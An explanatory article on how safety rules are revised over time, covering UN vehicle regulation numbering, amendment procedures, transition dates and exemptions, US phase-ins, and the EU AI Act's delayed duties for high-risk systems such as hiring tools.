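# Revising AI safety requirements over time: versions, transition periods, exemptions and expiry dates

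## Why changing a safety rule raises the question of existing products

Governments set safety rules for products such as cars, medicines and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and revise them as the technology changes and new evidence of harm emerges. By the time a revised rule takes effect, manufacturers have already built and sold products that met the old one. Governments must then decide whether those products may stay on sale, may stay in use, or must change. They do this through a transitional provision, a clause that sets out how a new or changed rule applies to products made, approved or sold under the old one.

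Suppose a software company lawfully sells an AI tool for ranking job applicants in 2026. Stricter duties on "high-risk" AI, which includes recruitment software, start on 2 December 2027 under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act of 2024. By that date, some employers will have used the tool unchanged for a year or more, while others will have received monthly updates. In January 2028, a new customer may ask for the 2026 version while the company is finishing a successor. Duties on matters such as risk management and human oversight don't specify which of these copies must comply, or from what day, so legislators have to decide that separately. The EU chose to exempt existing systems until their design changes significantly, which was one of several options.

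### Five groups of products

Vehicle regulators have decided for decades how rule changes should affect existing products, and they decide separately for different groups of products. In 2005 Japan and the European Commission proposed guidelines on transitional provisions to the UN forum that writes international vehicle regulations. Under their draft, published by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2005), rule drafters were to consider approvals, registrations of new vehicles, and vehicles already in use separately. The draft also distinguished between whole vehicles, components and replacement parts. Combining these lists "gives rise to many arrangements", according to the draft. The forum has since revised its guidelines, most recently in March 2021, when it adopted a third revision, according to the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs.

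Applied to the hiring tool, the groups that a new rule can reach are these:

- new designs, such as a successor that the company brings out in 2028
- new units of an old design, meaning the unchanged 2026 version when a new employer buys it in 2028
- units in use, such as a copy that an employer installed in 2026 and has left alone
- units in use that someone then updates, for instance the same copy after the company swaps in a new ranking model
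- replacement parts, which for software might mean a substitute for a language model that its supplier has retired

A single law can treat new models, new units of existing models and products already in use differently. The European Union's General Safety Regulation of 2019 made automatic emergency braking compulsory for cars and vans. From 6 July 2022, national authorities had to refuse approval to any new model without it. New vehicles of previously approved models could still be sold without it until 7 July 2024, when authorities had to stop registering them. The regulation ties its dates to approval, registration and the supply of components, so the owner of a car that was on the road in 2021 does not have to add anything. Until 6 January 2029, garages may fit vehicles already in use with new tyres that meet an older UN standard, provided the tyres were made before 7 July 2026.

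The differences follow from how much a change costs at each stage. While a car is still being designed, an engineer can simply add a braking sensor. Adding it to a model in production may mean new tooling, and adding it to cars in use means finding every owner and paying for the work. Replacement parts are a separate problem because they have to fit the old vehicle. If a new standard makes it impossible to produce a lamp for a ten-year-old lorry, the lorry has to come off the road when its lamp fails. The UNECE draft therefore let manufacturers keep supplying old-standard parts for vehicles in use where meeting the new requirements was not technically feasible.

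Updates make it harder to tell an existing product from a new one. Under the EU law that covers most industrial products, a product remains the same product after an ordinary repair. An overhaul can make it a new product, which needs a new assessment, if the overhaul changes the product's purpose or performance beyond what the maker's risk assessment foresaw and also changes the hazard or raises the risk. The same test applies to software updates.

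### Two ways to get it wrong

Manufacturers fear stranding, in which a lawful product with no new defect becomes unsaleable or unusable because it cannot meet a new rule in time. This happens often enough in the car trade that the law has a name for the affected vehicles. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the framework law on vehicle approval, defines an "end-of-series vehicle" as one in stock that can no longer be sold, registered or put into service because new technical requirements have taken effect and its approval does not cover them.

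The opposite failure is leaving an outdated rule in place. Products continue to be built to a requirement that regulators know is inadequate, either because an exemption allows it or because the rule was never revised. An outdated rule can also block safer designs that its drafters did not foresee.

When legislators choose a lead time, the interval before a new requirement applies to all new cars, they may have to trade lost sales against more cars built to the old standard. Suppose a manufacturer sells 100,000 cars a year of one model and needs two years to redesign it. With a lead time of one year, the manufacturer sells 100,000 more cars built to the old standard, then loses a year of sales, another 100,000 cars, while it finishes the redesign. With two years, it loses no sales but puts 200,000 old-standard cars on the road. With three years, that number could reach 300,000, and the extra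 year saves no sales.

In general, a manufacturer that sells *s* cars a year, needs *R* years for the redesign and has a lead time of *L* years can sell *s* × *L* cars built to the old standard. If *L* is shorter than *R*, it also loses *s* × (*R* − *L*) sales. The two quantities then add up to *s* × *R*, so each extra month of lead time replaces a month of lost sales with the same number of old-standard cars. Once *L* reaches *R*, more time only adds old-standard cars. *R* differs from one manufacturer to the next, and regulators rarely know it as well as the manufacturers do. A model still in development can take in a requirement well before an existing production line can, so giving the two groups separate dates eases the trade-off. This helps to explain the two braking dates.

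The EU faced the same trade-off with the AI Act. Duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities. Legislators concluded that keeping the date risked a significant increase in costs. They postponed the duties by sixteen months for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products like medical devices that already have their own safety laws. The delay gives companies time to comply, but it also gives vendors sixteen more months to sell new hiring tools free of those duties. Because existing systems are exempt, tools that go on the market in that period can stay outside the duties afterwards.

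### The events that trigger a rule

A transitional provision must be tied to an event, and the choice of event determines who comes under the new rule and who stays under the old one. For vehicles the main event is type approval, an authority's decision that a product design meets a rule, after which the manufacturer may sell identical units. The United Nations (1994) described the procedure in a text for the 1958 agreement behind the UN vehicle regulations. The manufacturer submits a prototype of the series production, and the authority verifies it and declares that it conforms. The authority does not then inspect every car. Under EU law, before each car is registered, the manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity stating that the car matches the approved type and complies with all the rules that applied when it was built.

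Regulators can act at several points in this chain. They can refuse approval to new designs and leave old approvals alone. They can also stop new units of an old design without cancelling its approval, by treating the certificates of individual cars as no longer valid and refusing to register them. The General Safety Regulation does this once the later of its two dates has passed.

Most other products need no approval from an authority before sale. Under EU law, the rules that apply to them depend on when they are placed on the market, meaning first supplied in the EU for distribution or use, whether paid or free. The European Commission stresses that this happens once for each individual product, which must meet the requirements in force at that moment. Even if a toaster model has sold for years, a unit that the manufacturer first supplies the day after a new rule starts to apply must meet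 that rule. (The AI Act's exemption does not follow this unit-by-unit approach.) Goods in the manufacturer's own warehouse have usually not been placed on the market, so they risk becoming unsellable when the rules change. Goods already supplied to a distributor normally have been, and shops can sell them under the old rules unless the law sets a limit. For example, child car seats that were approved under an older UN regulation and were on the EU market before 1 September 2023 could stay on sale for only one more year.

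Dates cause further confusion, because a law can exist for years before anyone has to obey it. A rule becomes law on the date it enters into force, but a duty under it must be met only from the application date. The General Safety Regulation entered into force in January 2020 and applied in general from July 2022. The exceptions were mostly articles that empower the European Commission to write detailed specifications, which applied from the start so that the specifications could exist before manufacturers had to meet them. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply to a hiring tool sold in 2026.

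### Who can change an AI system after release

A car has an owner and a manufacturer and is listed in a register. AI reaches users in three main forms, and who can change it depends on the form.

Many developers host their systems on their own servers and give customers access through a website or a programming interface. The developer can add a safeguard for every customer overnight or switch off an old version. Customers have little say unless their contract lets them stay on a fixed version for a time. The idea of a "unit" fits hosted systems badly because one running system may serve both a customer who joined in 2026 and one who joined today.

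An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download. Users run copies on their own machines and can retrain them, including to remove safeguards. The developer can publish a corrected version and urge people to switch, but it cannot alter or recall every copy. A rule that requires only the developer to update the model will cover future downloads from the developer's own page. To cover copies already in use, the rule has to apply to whoever runs them, which works only if regulators can find those people.

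The remaining form is AI built into a product such as a car, a medical device or an industrial machine. The product's manufacturer usually controls changes, sending them over a network or making them in a workshop, and the company that developed the AI may have no access. This form is closest to the vehicle case because regulators can count the designs, units and spare parts.

Real products mix these forms. The hiring tool might call a language model hosted by another company, and that company's updates can change the tool's rankings without any action by the vendor or the employer. If the vendor had built the tool on a downloaded model instead, the model would stay the same until the vendor changed it.

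EU legislators have begun to allow for the difference. In July 2026 they banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without consent. In the law's explanatory recitals, they noted that a provider that keeps effective control of its system, for instance through a web interface, could track and report misuse. The corrective measures they expect after misuse depend on how the provider released the system, for example as open source.

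### The pace of revision

The ban also shows how quickly a law on AI can become outdated. Legislators added the ban less than two years after the AI Act entered into force, citing technological and social developments since the Act's adoption, including the spread of "nudification" apps. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

Vehicle law changes on a longer timetable. Under the 2019 regulation, emergency braking had to detect vehicles and obstacles in the first phase, and pedestrians and cyclists in a second phase that began two years later. The Commission had to publish specifications for many of the new systems at least fifteen months before the requirement applied, and at least thirty-six months before for the rules on what lorry drivers can see directly from the cab. It reviews the whole regulation every five years, starting in 2027.

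Medicines change even less. The molecule a regulator approves stays the same for as long as the company sells it, and a different molecule needs its own trials, which usually take years. But the evidence about the drug and the tests that regulators require do change.

AI developers work on shorter timescales than car makers. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, all within well under half of the fifteen months' notice that car makers get for a braking specification. The AI Act's duties for hiring tools start forty months after the Act entered into force. A hosted tool may go through many versions in that time, so a transitional provision that covers "the product on the market in 2026" may soon describe something that no customer is using. But a downloaded copy of an open-weight model can stay unchanged on a company's server for the whole forty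 months and long after.

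## How UN vehicle regulations are numbered and amended

A manufacturer that sells one car model in forty countries needs to know which version of each safety rule those countries will accept, and until when. For much of the car trade, the answer is set under a treaty concluded in Geneva in 1958, usually called the 1958 Agreement. Its members, known as contracting parties, write common technical regulations, for example on brakes, lamps and seat belts, and recognise one another's type approvals. If the Dutch authority approves a headlamp, Japan must allow it onto its market without further tests, provided both countries apply the headlamp regulation. Parties choose which regulations to apply and can keep their own national rules, as long as they accept UN approvals as an alternative. According to UNECE's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019), the agreement then had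 56 parties and 149 regulations.

The third revision of the agreement (United Nations, 2016) took effect in September 2017. It treats each regulation as a sequence of versions, starting with the original text and adding a new version with each amendment. Each approval belongs to a particular version, so when a regulation changes, the parties can decide what happens to the approvals granted under each version.

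### Series, supplements and corrigenda

The UN forum that drafts the regulations has three ways to change one: a series of amendments, a supplement or a corrigendum. UNECE's 2005 draft guidelines defined all three. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the forum drew largely on its existing guidelines when it rewrote them in 2017.

A series of amendments is a numbered new version of a regulation that changes the technical requirements a product must meet to gain approval, and it always changes the approval mark. Under the 2005 draft, even a minor technical change calls for a new series if the requirements change from a certain date. The test is whether authorities will need to distinguish products approved under the new requirements from those approved under the old ones. Approvals under the preceding series can remain valid, but other countries don't have to accept them once the new series enters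 into force, unless the new series sets a later date.

A supplement is a smaller amendment that leaves the approval mark unchanged. Drafters may use it to clarify a test procedure or to permit something nobody foresaw when the regulation was written, but not to add requirements. Existing approvals remain valid, and every party applying the regulation must keep recognising them. A supplement normally applies to approval procedures that start after it enters into force. If manufacturers need time to prepare for a revised test, the supplement can let authorities use the old text for some months.

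A corrigendum corrects the published text. It takes effect as if the corrected wording had been there from the start, so it needs no transition.

Anyone who knows the format can read the version off an approval number. The United Nations text gives the example `E4*58R00/00*0004*02`:

- `E4` is the country that granted the approval, here the Netherlands.
- `58R00/00` is Regulation No. 58 in its original version. The digits before the slash give the series and those after it give the supplement.
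- `0004` means that this was the fourth approval the Netherlands issued under the regulation.
- `02` means that the Dutch authority has extended the approval twice.

The mark on the product shows the series and the approval's serial number but not the supplement. An inspector can therefore look at a lamp and tell which series it meets without contacting the manufacturer.

Extensions matter because manufacturers keep changing products after approval. They must report each change to the authority that granted the approval. If the change is unlikely to have an appreciable adverse effect on safety or the environment, and the product still complies, the authority may simply reissue the affected pages of the file, which counts as a revision. If the change calls for further tests, the authority handles it as an extension, and it can also decide that the product needs a new approval. A manufacturer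 may ask for an extension to move an old approval up to a later series, once the product meets that series. (Software updates have a regulation of their own, No. 156.)

### How an amendment becomes binding

Specialist working parties prepare a proposal and the forum discusses it, but an Administrative Committee of the contracting parties makes the decision. Only parties that apply the regulation can vote on amending it. At least half of them must be represented, and four-fifths of those present and voting must agree. The previous revision required only two-thirds, according to OICA's *The 58 Agreement* (2015), a set of questions and answers from the international association of car makers.

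UNECE then notifies the parties that apply the regulation, and they have six months to object. The amendment passes unless more than one-fifth of them do.

GlobalAutoRegs's *UN R157* (2023), for example, records a vote on a supplement to the regulation on automated lane keeping. Of the 58 parties applying that regulation, 39 were present and all voted in favour. The required four-fifths majority was 32 votes. Twelve objections over the next six months would have stopped the supplement. The EU casts the votes of its 27 member states, so it can block an amendment on its own, but it does not have enough votes to pass one on its own at a meeting of this size.

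An amendment that passes binds every party applying the regulation, including those that objected, whereas a party that objects to an entirely new regulation stays outside it. All of them must then accept approvals to the latest version of the amended regulation. A party can still stop applying the regulation by giving one year's notice, and during that year it only has to accept approvals to the versions that applied to it when it gave notice. Australia, for example, stopped applying Regulation No. 147, on couplings for agricultural vehicles, in December 2024 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2025).

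Because of the objection period, even an urgent amendment needs more than six months to get from the vote to entry into force.

### The dates in a new series

Entry into force only makes the new approvals available. The 2005 guidelines provide for later dates on which the old approvals lose their effect in stages. The table shows these dates for an invented example, the 03 series of a braking regulation, which enters into force on 1 January 2027. The series becomes compulsory for new types after 24 months and for first registration after 48 months.

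| Stage | What changes | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | Manufacturers can request approval to the 03 series | 1 January 2027 |
| Compulsory for new types | New UN approvals require compliance with the 03 series | 1 January 2029 |
| Refusal at national approval | Countries may refuse to approve a car model whose brakes have only an 02-series approval | 1 January 2029 |
| Refusal at first registration | Countries may refuse to register a new car that does not meet the 03 series | 1 January 2031 |
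| End of validity (optional) | Approvals to the 02 series become void | None |

UN approval and national approval have separate dates because a UN approval typically covers one system, such as the brakes, while a national or EU approval covers the whole car. If the drafters leave out the dates for new types and for refusal, these default to the date of entry into force, so a careless omission could leave every car in production without an approval that other countries must accept. If they leave out the end of validity, old approvals stay valid, but no other country has to accept them after the refusal dates.

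A series that changes the requirements for lorries but not for cars can also keep old car approvals fully valid. If the parties agree, a series can include a clause under which they accept all old approvals indefinitely.

The forum has changed the wording of these clauses since 2005. Under the older text, authorities could grant only new-series approvals once the date for new types had passed. More recent clauses instead govern which approvals countries must accept. In March 2018 the forum settled the dates for a new series of Regulation No. 79, on steering. From 1 September 2019, countries no longer had to accept approvals to the preceding series "first issued after" that date, GlobalAutoRegs reports. New clauses are still based on the guidelines' third revision, with an amendment the forum adopted in June 2024.

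### Four cars under the example

Suppose a country enforces each date in the table as soon as it is allowed to.

Suppose a hatchback model was approved to the 02 series in 2025, and a customer registers one in May 2028. The 03 series never affects this car, even if the owner sells it in 2033, because the sale is not a first registration and the braking regulation does not cover cars already in use.

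The manufacturer of a new saloon model obtains an 02-series approval for the brakes, and national approval for the whole car, in November 2028, a few weeks before the deadline. It can then sell the saloon with the old brakes for about 25 months, until the end of 2030. A manufacturer that expects not to meet the new standard therefore has good reason to hurry its approvals through, and the regulation does not prevent this.

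A van submitted to the approval authority in March 2029 needs brakes that meet the 03 series of amendments, which its engineers will have known about since before 2027.

Finally, another hatchback leaves the factory in October 2030 and sits unsold at a dealer until February 2031. The country can refuse to register it, although it is identical to the one on the road since 2028. The manufacturer could have avoided this by selling the car before the new year, or by fitting better brakes and getting the approval extended to the 03 series. Otherwise it has to rely on national law making an exception for end-of-series vehicles.

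If the hatchback sells 100,000 units a year, 400,000 of them can reach the road with the old brakes between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030. A single date of 1 January 2029 for all new cars would have halved that number, but the manufacturer might have lost sales if it could not change over its production line in time.

### Approvals to older versions

Under the previous revision of the agreement, an authority could approve products only under the latest amendment in force, subject to the transitional dates. OICA describes one exception, in which the unamended regulation remained an official alternative if at least a fifth of the parties declared that they would continue to apply it.

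Article 12(4) of the third revision now lets any party that applies a regulation issue approvals to any earlier version, even if the transitional provisions rule it out. Other parties must accept approvals to the latest version. They may also accept approvals to earlier versions, but they don't have to unless a transitional provision requires it.

In the example, a country with its own van factory could still approve the van to the 02 series in March 2029. The manufacturer could sell it there and in any other country that accepted it, and the EU could refuse it. But the country with the factory would also have to accept foreign vans approved to the 03 series.

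An outdated rule can therefore survive for as long as one government wants it, and cars built to it will stay on that country's roads for years afterwards. But the government cannot make its neighbours accept those cars, or use the old rule to keep out cars that meet the new one. The preamble to the revision lists a larger membership as one of its aims, and the option probably helps with that, because a country that isn't ready to demand the newest standard from its own industry can still join.

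### Exemptions for new technology

Keeping old versions of a regulation available does not help a manufacturer whose design is better than what the rule requires but still breaks it. For example, if every version requires a mechanical link between the pedal and the brakes, the manufacturer cannot use an electronic link that works at least as well.

Schedule 7 of the agreement lets manufacturers seek approval for technology that conflicts with a regulation. The manufacturer applies to a national authority, which may grant a provisional approval straight away. This approval is valid only in that country, although others may choose to accept it. The authority then sends the Administrative Committee a file explaining why the technology conflicts with the regulation. The file must include tests showing that the technology provides at least the level of safety and environmental protection that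 the regulation requires.

The committee considers the request at its next session, provided that the file arrived at least three months before. It can authorise the exemption with four-fifths of the votes. Parties then have one month to object, and the exemption is blocked if more than one-fifth of those applying the regulation do so. Otherwise, the other parties must accept it, except those that objected or gave notice that they would not accept it immediately. The committee may set a time limit of at least thirty-six months.

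The country that grants the exemption must also propose amending the regulation to accommodate the technology, no later than the next session of the responsible working party. If it doesn't, it must withdraw the exemption. Once the amended regulation is in force, the manufacturer can apply for an ordinary approval, which replaces the exemption. If the amendment is late, the committee can extend the exemption.

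After a refusal, a country that decides to withdraw the provisional approval must give six months' notice, and the approval must have lasted at least twelve months in total. Manufacturers therefore get some time to keep selling the product, but this leaves a product that the committee has turned down on one country's market during that time.

The proof of equivalent safety is the weak point, because it depends on having an existing requirement to compare against. A laboratory can measure an electronic brake's stopping distances against the old requirement, but a technology that does a job no earlier product did may have no such requirement, in which case the forum has to write a new regulation.

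### Automated lane keeping

The forum did that for automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, brakes and accelerates within its lane while the driver stays ready to take over on request. It adopted UN Regulation No. 157 in June 2020, and the regulation took effect in January 2021. The original version allowed these systems only at speeds up to 60 km/h and on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, which in practice meant traffic jams on motorways.

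In June 2022, two years after the first vote, the forum adopted the 01 series of amendments, which raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed the car to change lanes by itself. The amendments took effect in January 2023.

A higher speed limit calls for a new series of amendments rather than a supplement, even though it permits faster systems without requiring them. A car driving itself at 130 km/h has to detect obstacles much further ahead than one in a traffic jam, and authorities need to know whether it has passed tests for that. With a series, they can tell from the approval number, where `157R00` stands for the original version and `157R01` for the later one.

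Because countries must accept the latest version of a regulation, a country that signed up to this one in 2021, when it covered only slow traffic, had to accept approvals for motorway-speed systems two years later or give notice to leave. It could still use its own traffic law to restrict when drivers may switch the system on.

The higher speed limit gave little reason to phase out the old approvals, because a car approved for 60 km/h is no more dangerous after the limit rises than it was before. In the braking example, by contrast, the old approvals let weaker brakes onto the road. When a series of amendments only expands what is permitted, the parties can accept old approvals indefinitely with little loss of safety.

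The supplement that won all 39 votes came later and made a much smaller change. It removed Regulation No. 157's requirement for an approval under Regulation No. 10, on electromagnetic compatibility, and left only a reference to No. 10's provisions.

### Supplement or series?

The numbering works well as long as drafters choose the right kind of amendment. Manufacturers can see years ahead which approvals will be worth having, and customs officers and registration clerks can check a product without reading the regulation. But for years, some drafters put new requirements into supplements as a shortcut, because a supplement needs no transition dates and no new mark.

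This did limited harm before 2017. If a manufacturer changed an approved car and asked for an extension, the authority normally disregarded supplements adopted after the original approval. But under the third revision, every supplement applies to extensions unless it exempts them, as GlobalAutoRegs explains. For example, if a manufacturer changed the rear lamps in 2018 on a car first approved in 2014, extending the approval might suddenly mean meeting requirements that earlier supplements had introduced without any lead time.

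OICA anticipated this problem and in November 2017 asked the forum to exempt extensions from supplements adopted that March and June, whose drafters could not have known about the new presumption. The forum did not support the request, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed amendments to "Guideline to Regulatory Procedures"* (2017).

OICA, the car makers' association, returned to the forum in March 2018 with IMMA, the motorcycle manufacturers' association. IMMA brought an example from the regulation on motorcycle lamps. OICA wanted the forum to suspend the relevant paragraph of the guidelines because several requests for extensions were already in progress. Australia was willing to amend the guidelines, but the EU refused to deviate from them quickly and first wanted a full list of the affected regulations. The minutes reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs show that the forum nevertheless accepted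 the industry's main point, that some supplements would require major technical changes to existing vehicle types.

That June, the forum repeated that supplements must not impose new requirements or change a regulation's stringency, and decided that the earlier practice "must be avoided". It suspended the new presumption until 31 December 2019 for supplements to nine regulations, including those on seat belts, lighting and emissions (GlobalAutoRegs, *1958 Agreement*, 2018). The working parties were to amend the texts in the meantime.

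It took manufacturers seven months to get relief from requirements that should never have been in supplements. The forum had had a rule against this since 2005 but broke it repeatedly, and it acted only after manufacturers had listed the cases themselves. Any law in which small changes take effect at once and large ones come with a transition needs someone to check how changes are classified, because a drafter in a hurry will tend to call a change small.

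### The cost of keeping many versions

Each series can stay in use for years after the next one arrives, and it still needs maintenance during that time. In November 2022 the forum considered Supplement 17 to the 06 series of Regulation No. 48, on the installation of lamps, along with Supplement 4 to the 07 series and Supplement 2 to the 08 series, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Consideration of draft amendments to existing UN Regulations submitted by GRE* (2022). A flaw common to all three series would need a separate correction in each. The lighting experts were preparing a 09 series by late 2023, and OICA was already seeking a longer transition for heavy commercial vehicles.

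Finding out what the law requires also takes work. The UN's lawyers advised that only the texts the Administrative Committee voted on are legally binding. The secretariat also publishes consolidated versions, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Changes in WP.29 Regulations and other Instruments* notes that these are for convenience. An engineer working to the 06 series of the lamp regulation can use the consolidated version, which has no legal force, or assemble the binding text from the series and its seventeen supplements.

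Even the standard clauses have caused confusion. By 2023 experts on crash safety were unsure whether "the preceding series of amendments" meant only the series immediately before the new one or all earlier ones, since "series" can be singular or plural. On the narrow reading, a clause that ends the duty to accept old approvals might not cover a product approved two series ago. GlobalAutoRegs' *1958 Agreement* (2023) describes a proposal to settle the question. In 2024 the forum had to consider a supplement to the motorcycle brake regulation because the regulation's transition clauses had unintentionally departed from the guidelines, according to a list published by EU Monitor.

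The volume of changes makes such slips likely. The European Commission (2025) sought an EU position on modifications to 31 UN regulations in a single proposal.

The forum has tried to reduce the load. The 2005 draft urged drafters to group changes to the same regulation and to delete obsolete transition clauses. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the secretariat later proposed that all new series enter into force on 1 September each year, and four working parties had no objection. A common date gives manufacturers one deadline a year to plan for, but an improvement ready in October has to wait eleven months.

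## Setting the dates on which new rules apply

A common date such as 1 September sets the day of the year on which a new requirement starts, but legislators still have to choose the year. They usually do so before anyone knows how long a redesign will take or whether the tests, technical standards and assessors will be ready. If they allow too little time, they either keep products off the market or have to postpone the date after some companies have already paid to meet it.

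### New models, new cars and leftover stock

The EU required emergency braking on new car models from July 2022 and on all new cars from July 2024, which suits car makers' product cycles. A manufacturer that launched a model in 2021 had about three years to add the system, and one with an ageing model could stop selling it in 2024 instead of redesigning it.

On the later date, though, some unsold cars would inevitably still lack the system. The EU's framework law on vehicle approval lets countries register these end-of-series vehicles within limits. The vehicle must have been in the EU while its approval was still valid. Complete cars can be registered for twelve months after the approval expires, and vehicles built in stages by several companies, such as a camper van built on another company's chassis, for eighteen months.

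Each country also limits the number of end-of-series vehicles in one of two ways. It can cap end-of-series cars at 10% of the cars of the affected types that entered service there in the previous year (30% for vans, lorries and buses). Or it can admit only vehicles whose certificates of conformity had been valid for at least three months when the new rule invalidated them.

Suppose a country registered 20,000 hatchbacks of one type in 2023, and dealers still had 2,600 in stock without emergency braking on 7 July 2024. Under the cap, they could register 2,000 by July 2025 and would have to export or convert the other 600. Under the certificate test, they could register any hatchback certified by early April, but not one built in June. The cap limits how much stock a manufacturer can build up before the deadline, while the certificate test only prevents a last-minute rush.

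### Lead times and phase-ins in the United States

Under American law, a new vehicle safety standard must take effect between 180 days and one year after the government issues it, unless the government finds good cause for a different date and publishes its reasons. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has used that exception to allow several years for expensive changes.

It did so in April 2007 for electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding. Instead of setting one date for new models and another for all new cars, NHTSA required a rising share of each manufacturer's production to comply:

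| Production year starting | Minimum share with stability control |
|---|---|
| September 2008 | 55% |
| September 2009 | 75% |
| September 2010 | 95% |
| September 2011 | 100% |

A manufacturer that builds 100,000 cars a year could therefore build 45,000 without the system in the first year, 25,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, a total of 75,000. If NHTSA had set a single date of September 2011, the manufacturer could have built up to 300,000 without it. With a single date of September 2008, it could have built none, but it would have lost sales of every model that wasn't ready. In general, a manufacturer that builds *s* cars a year and must equip shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on of them in successive years can build *s* × [(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) + …] cars to the old standard.

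Percentages also let each manufacturer decide which models to change first. A manufacturer could begin with those already due for a redesign, so NHTSA did not need to know each company's production schedule.

Manufacturers that equipped cars ahead of schedule earned credits. If the manufacturer in the example equipped 65,000 cars in the first year, 10,000 more than it had to, it could count the surplus towards the second year and equip 65,000 instead of 75,000. All cars built from September 2011 had to comply, whatever credits a manufacturer had left. The credits did little to reduce safety, because for each car that later went without the system, another had received it sooner.

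NHTSA had originally proposed 30%, 60% and 90% for the first three years. It could raise these shares because the technology was spreading anyway, and about 29% of 2006 models already had it. But with a percentage, a car's build date doesn't show whether it should comply. Manufacturers had to report their production figures so that NHTSA could check the shares. The scheme would be hard to copy for a hosted AI system, which has no production line to convert in stages.

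NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking set a much longer lead time. NHTSA had proposed three years for most of the requirements, but the final rule gave most manufacturers until 1 September 2029 and small ones another year. Most new cars already had some form of emergency braking, but the rule demanded better performance, requiring cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in the dark. Despite this lead time, the main manufacturers' association asked a federal court in January 2025 to overturn the rule, arguing that available technology could not meet it in practice.

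### Why the AI Act's dates moved

The EU's AI Act also originally set separate dates. According to the law firm Cooley, high-risk AI built into products covered by their own safety laws had until 2 August 2027 to comply, a year longer than stand-alone systems such as hiring tools.

Legislators chose those dates expecting harmonised standards to be ready. These are technical standards that, once cited by the EU, give those who follow them a presumption of compliance with the law. The Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, but gives no figure or test. A vendor can run the tests in a standard if there is one, but otherwise has to decide what is appropriate and defend that decision to a regulator afterwards. The European Commission had asked the European standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline.

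Many national governments also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would supervise the law, according to the head of TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies. Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* quotes her as saying that without those authorities, the EU could not recognise the independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems. Some companies therefore could not have complied on time.

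The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, less than nine months before the rules were due to apply. The European Union published the amending regulation on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Until then, companies had to plan for a deadline that was still law, though almost everyone expected it to be postponed. The law firm William Fry advised clients in *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) to keep preparing, since it was not clear that the proposal would pass.

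That was sound legal advice, but it put careful companies at a disadvantage. A hiring-tool vendor that followed it would have been ready sixteen months early, while a competitor that bet on the delay could put off the expense and see the standards first. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports the Commission's estimate that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million in administrative costs. A company that had already done the work would get little of that saving.

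### A fixed date or a condition

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) originally proposed that the duties start after the Commission had formally decided that enough support for compliance was available, rather than on a fixed new date. Stand-alone systems would have had to comply six months after that decision, and AI in regulated products twelve months after it. If no decision came, the duties would have started on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

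If the Commission had made its decision on 1 March 2027, for instance, the duties for hiring tools would have started on 1 September 2027 and those for AI in medical devices on 1 March 2028. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed when the duties for hiring tools started, because the final date would have come first.

The Council, which represents national governments, and the Parliament both rejected the mechanism, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). They kept the two final dates as fixed start dates, so companies got the longest delay that the Commission's proposal would have allowed.

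Supporters of tying the dates to standards argued that companies should not have to comply before they could find out how. Niestadt reports that SME United, a small-business association, asked for the dates to depend on standards and official guidance. Two telecommunications associations wanted a full year after the standards were in place. The European Economic and Social Committee, an official advisory body, also backed the link to standards. A missing standard hurts small companies more than large ones, which can pay lawyers and engineers to interpret the law.

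Critics objected that companies could not plan around a movable deadline. William Fry pointed out that companies did not know when the standards would be in place or when the Commission would make its decision. A vendor might have learned of its deadline only six months ahead. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay but asked for fixed dates. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities also questioned whether a movable deadline would undermine legal certainty, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The European Parliament adopted fixed dates by 569 votes to 45, and its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives predictability and legal certainty as the reasons.

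The condition was also weaker than its supporters wanted. The Commission had to find that support for complying was available, but this support could include common specifications or guidelines, which the Commission produces itself, as well as harmonised standards. It could have started the countdown to the rules applying by publishing guidelines while the standards were unfinished. It would have been judging its own progress while companies lobbied it to wait and consumer groups lobbied it to act.

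Under both versions, the duties would begin by a final date even if the standards were not ready. In practice, the versions differed in whether the duties could start before December 2027. The standards were so late that an early start was unlikely, but the possibility would have left every company uncertain in the meantime, so the fixed dates were probably the better choice. But the Commission published no impact assessment comparing the two. It called the amendments technical and said there were no options that could meaningfully be tested.

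A condition in EU vehicle law works differently. Since 2022 the EU has allowed manufacturers to sell driverless vehicles for certain uses under a simplified scheme, with no more than 1,500 registrations a year for each type. In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the European Commission prepared to lift the cap for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at very low speed. UN rules on steering and braking had by then made ordinary approval possible, and the Commission added further safety tests. The cap stayed in place while those rules were unfinished, so manufacturers had a reason to help finish them. Under the proposal for the AI Act, by contrast, the duties would not have applied to companies while the standards were unfinished, so the companies whose engineers help to write the standards would have gained from delay.

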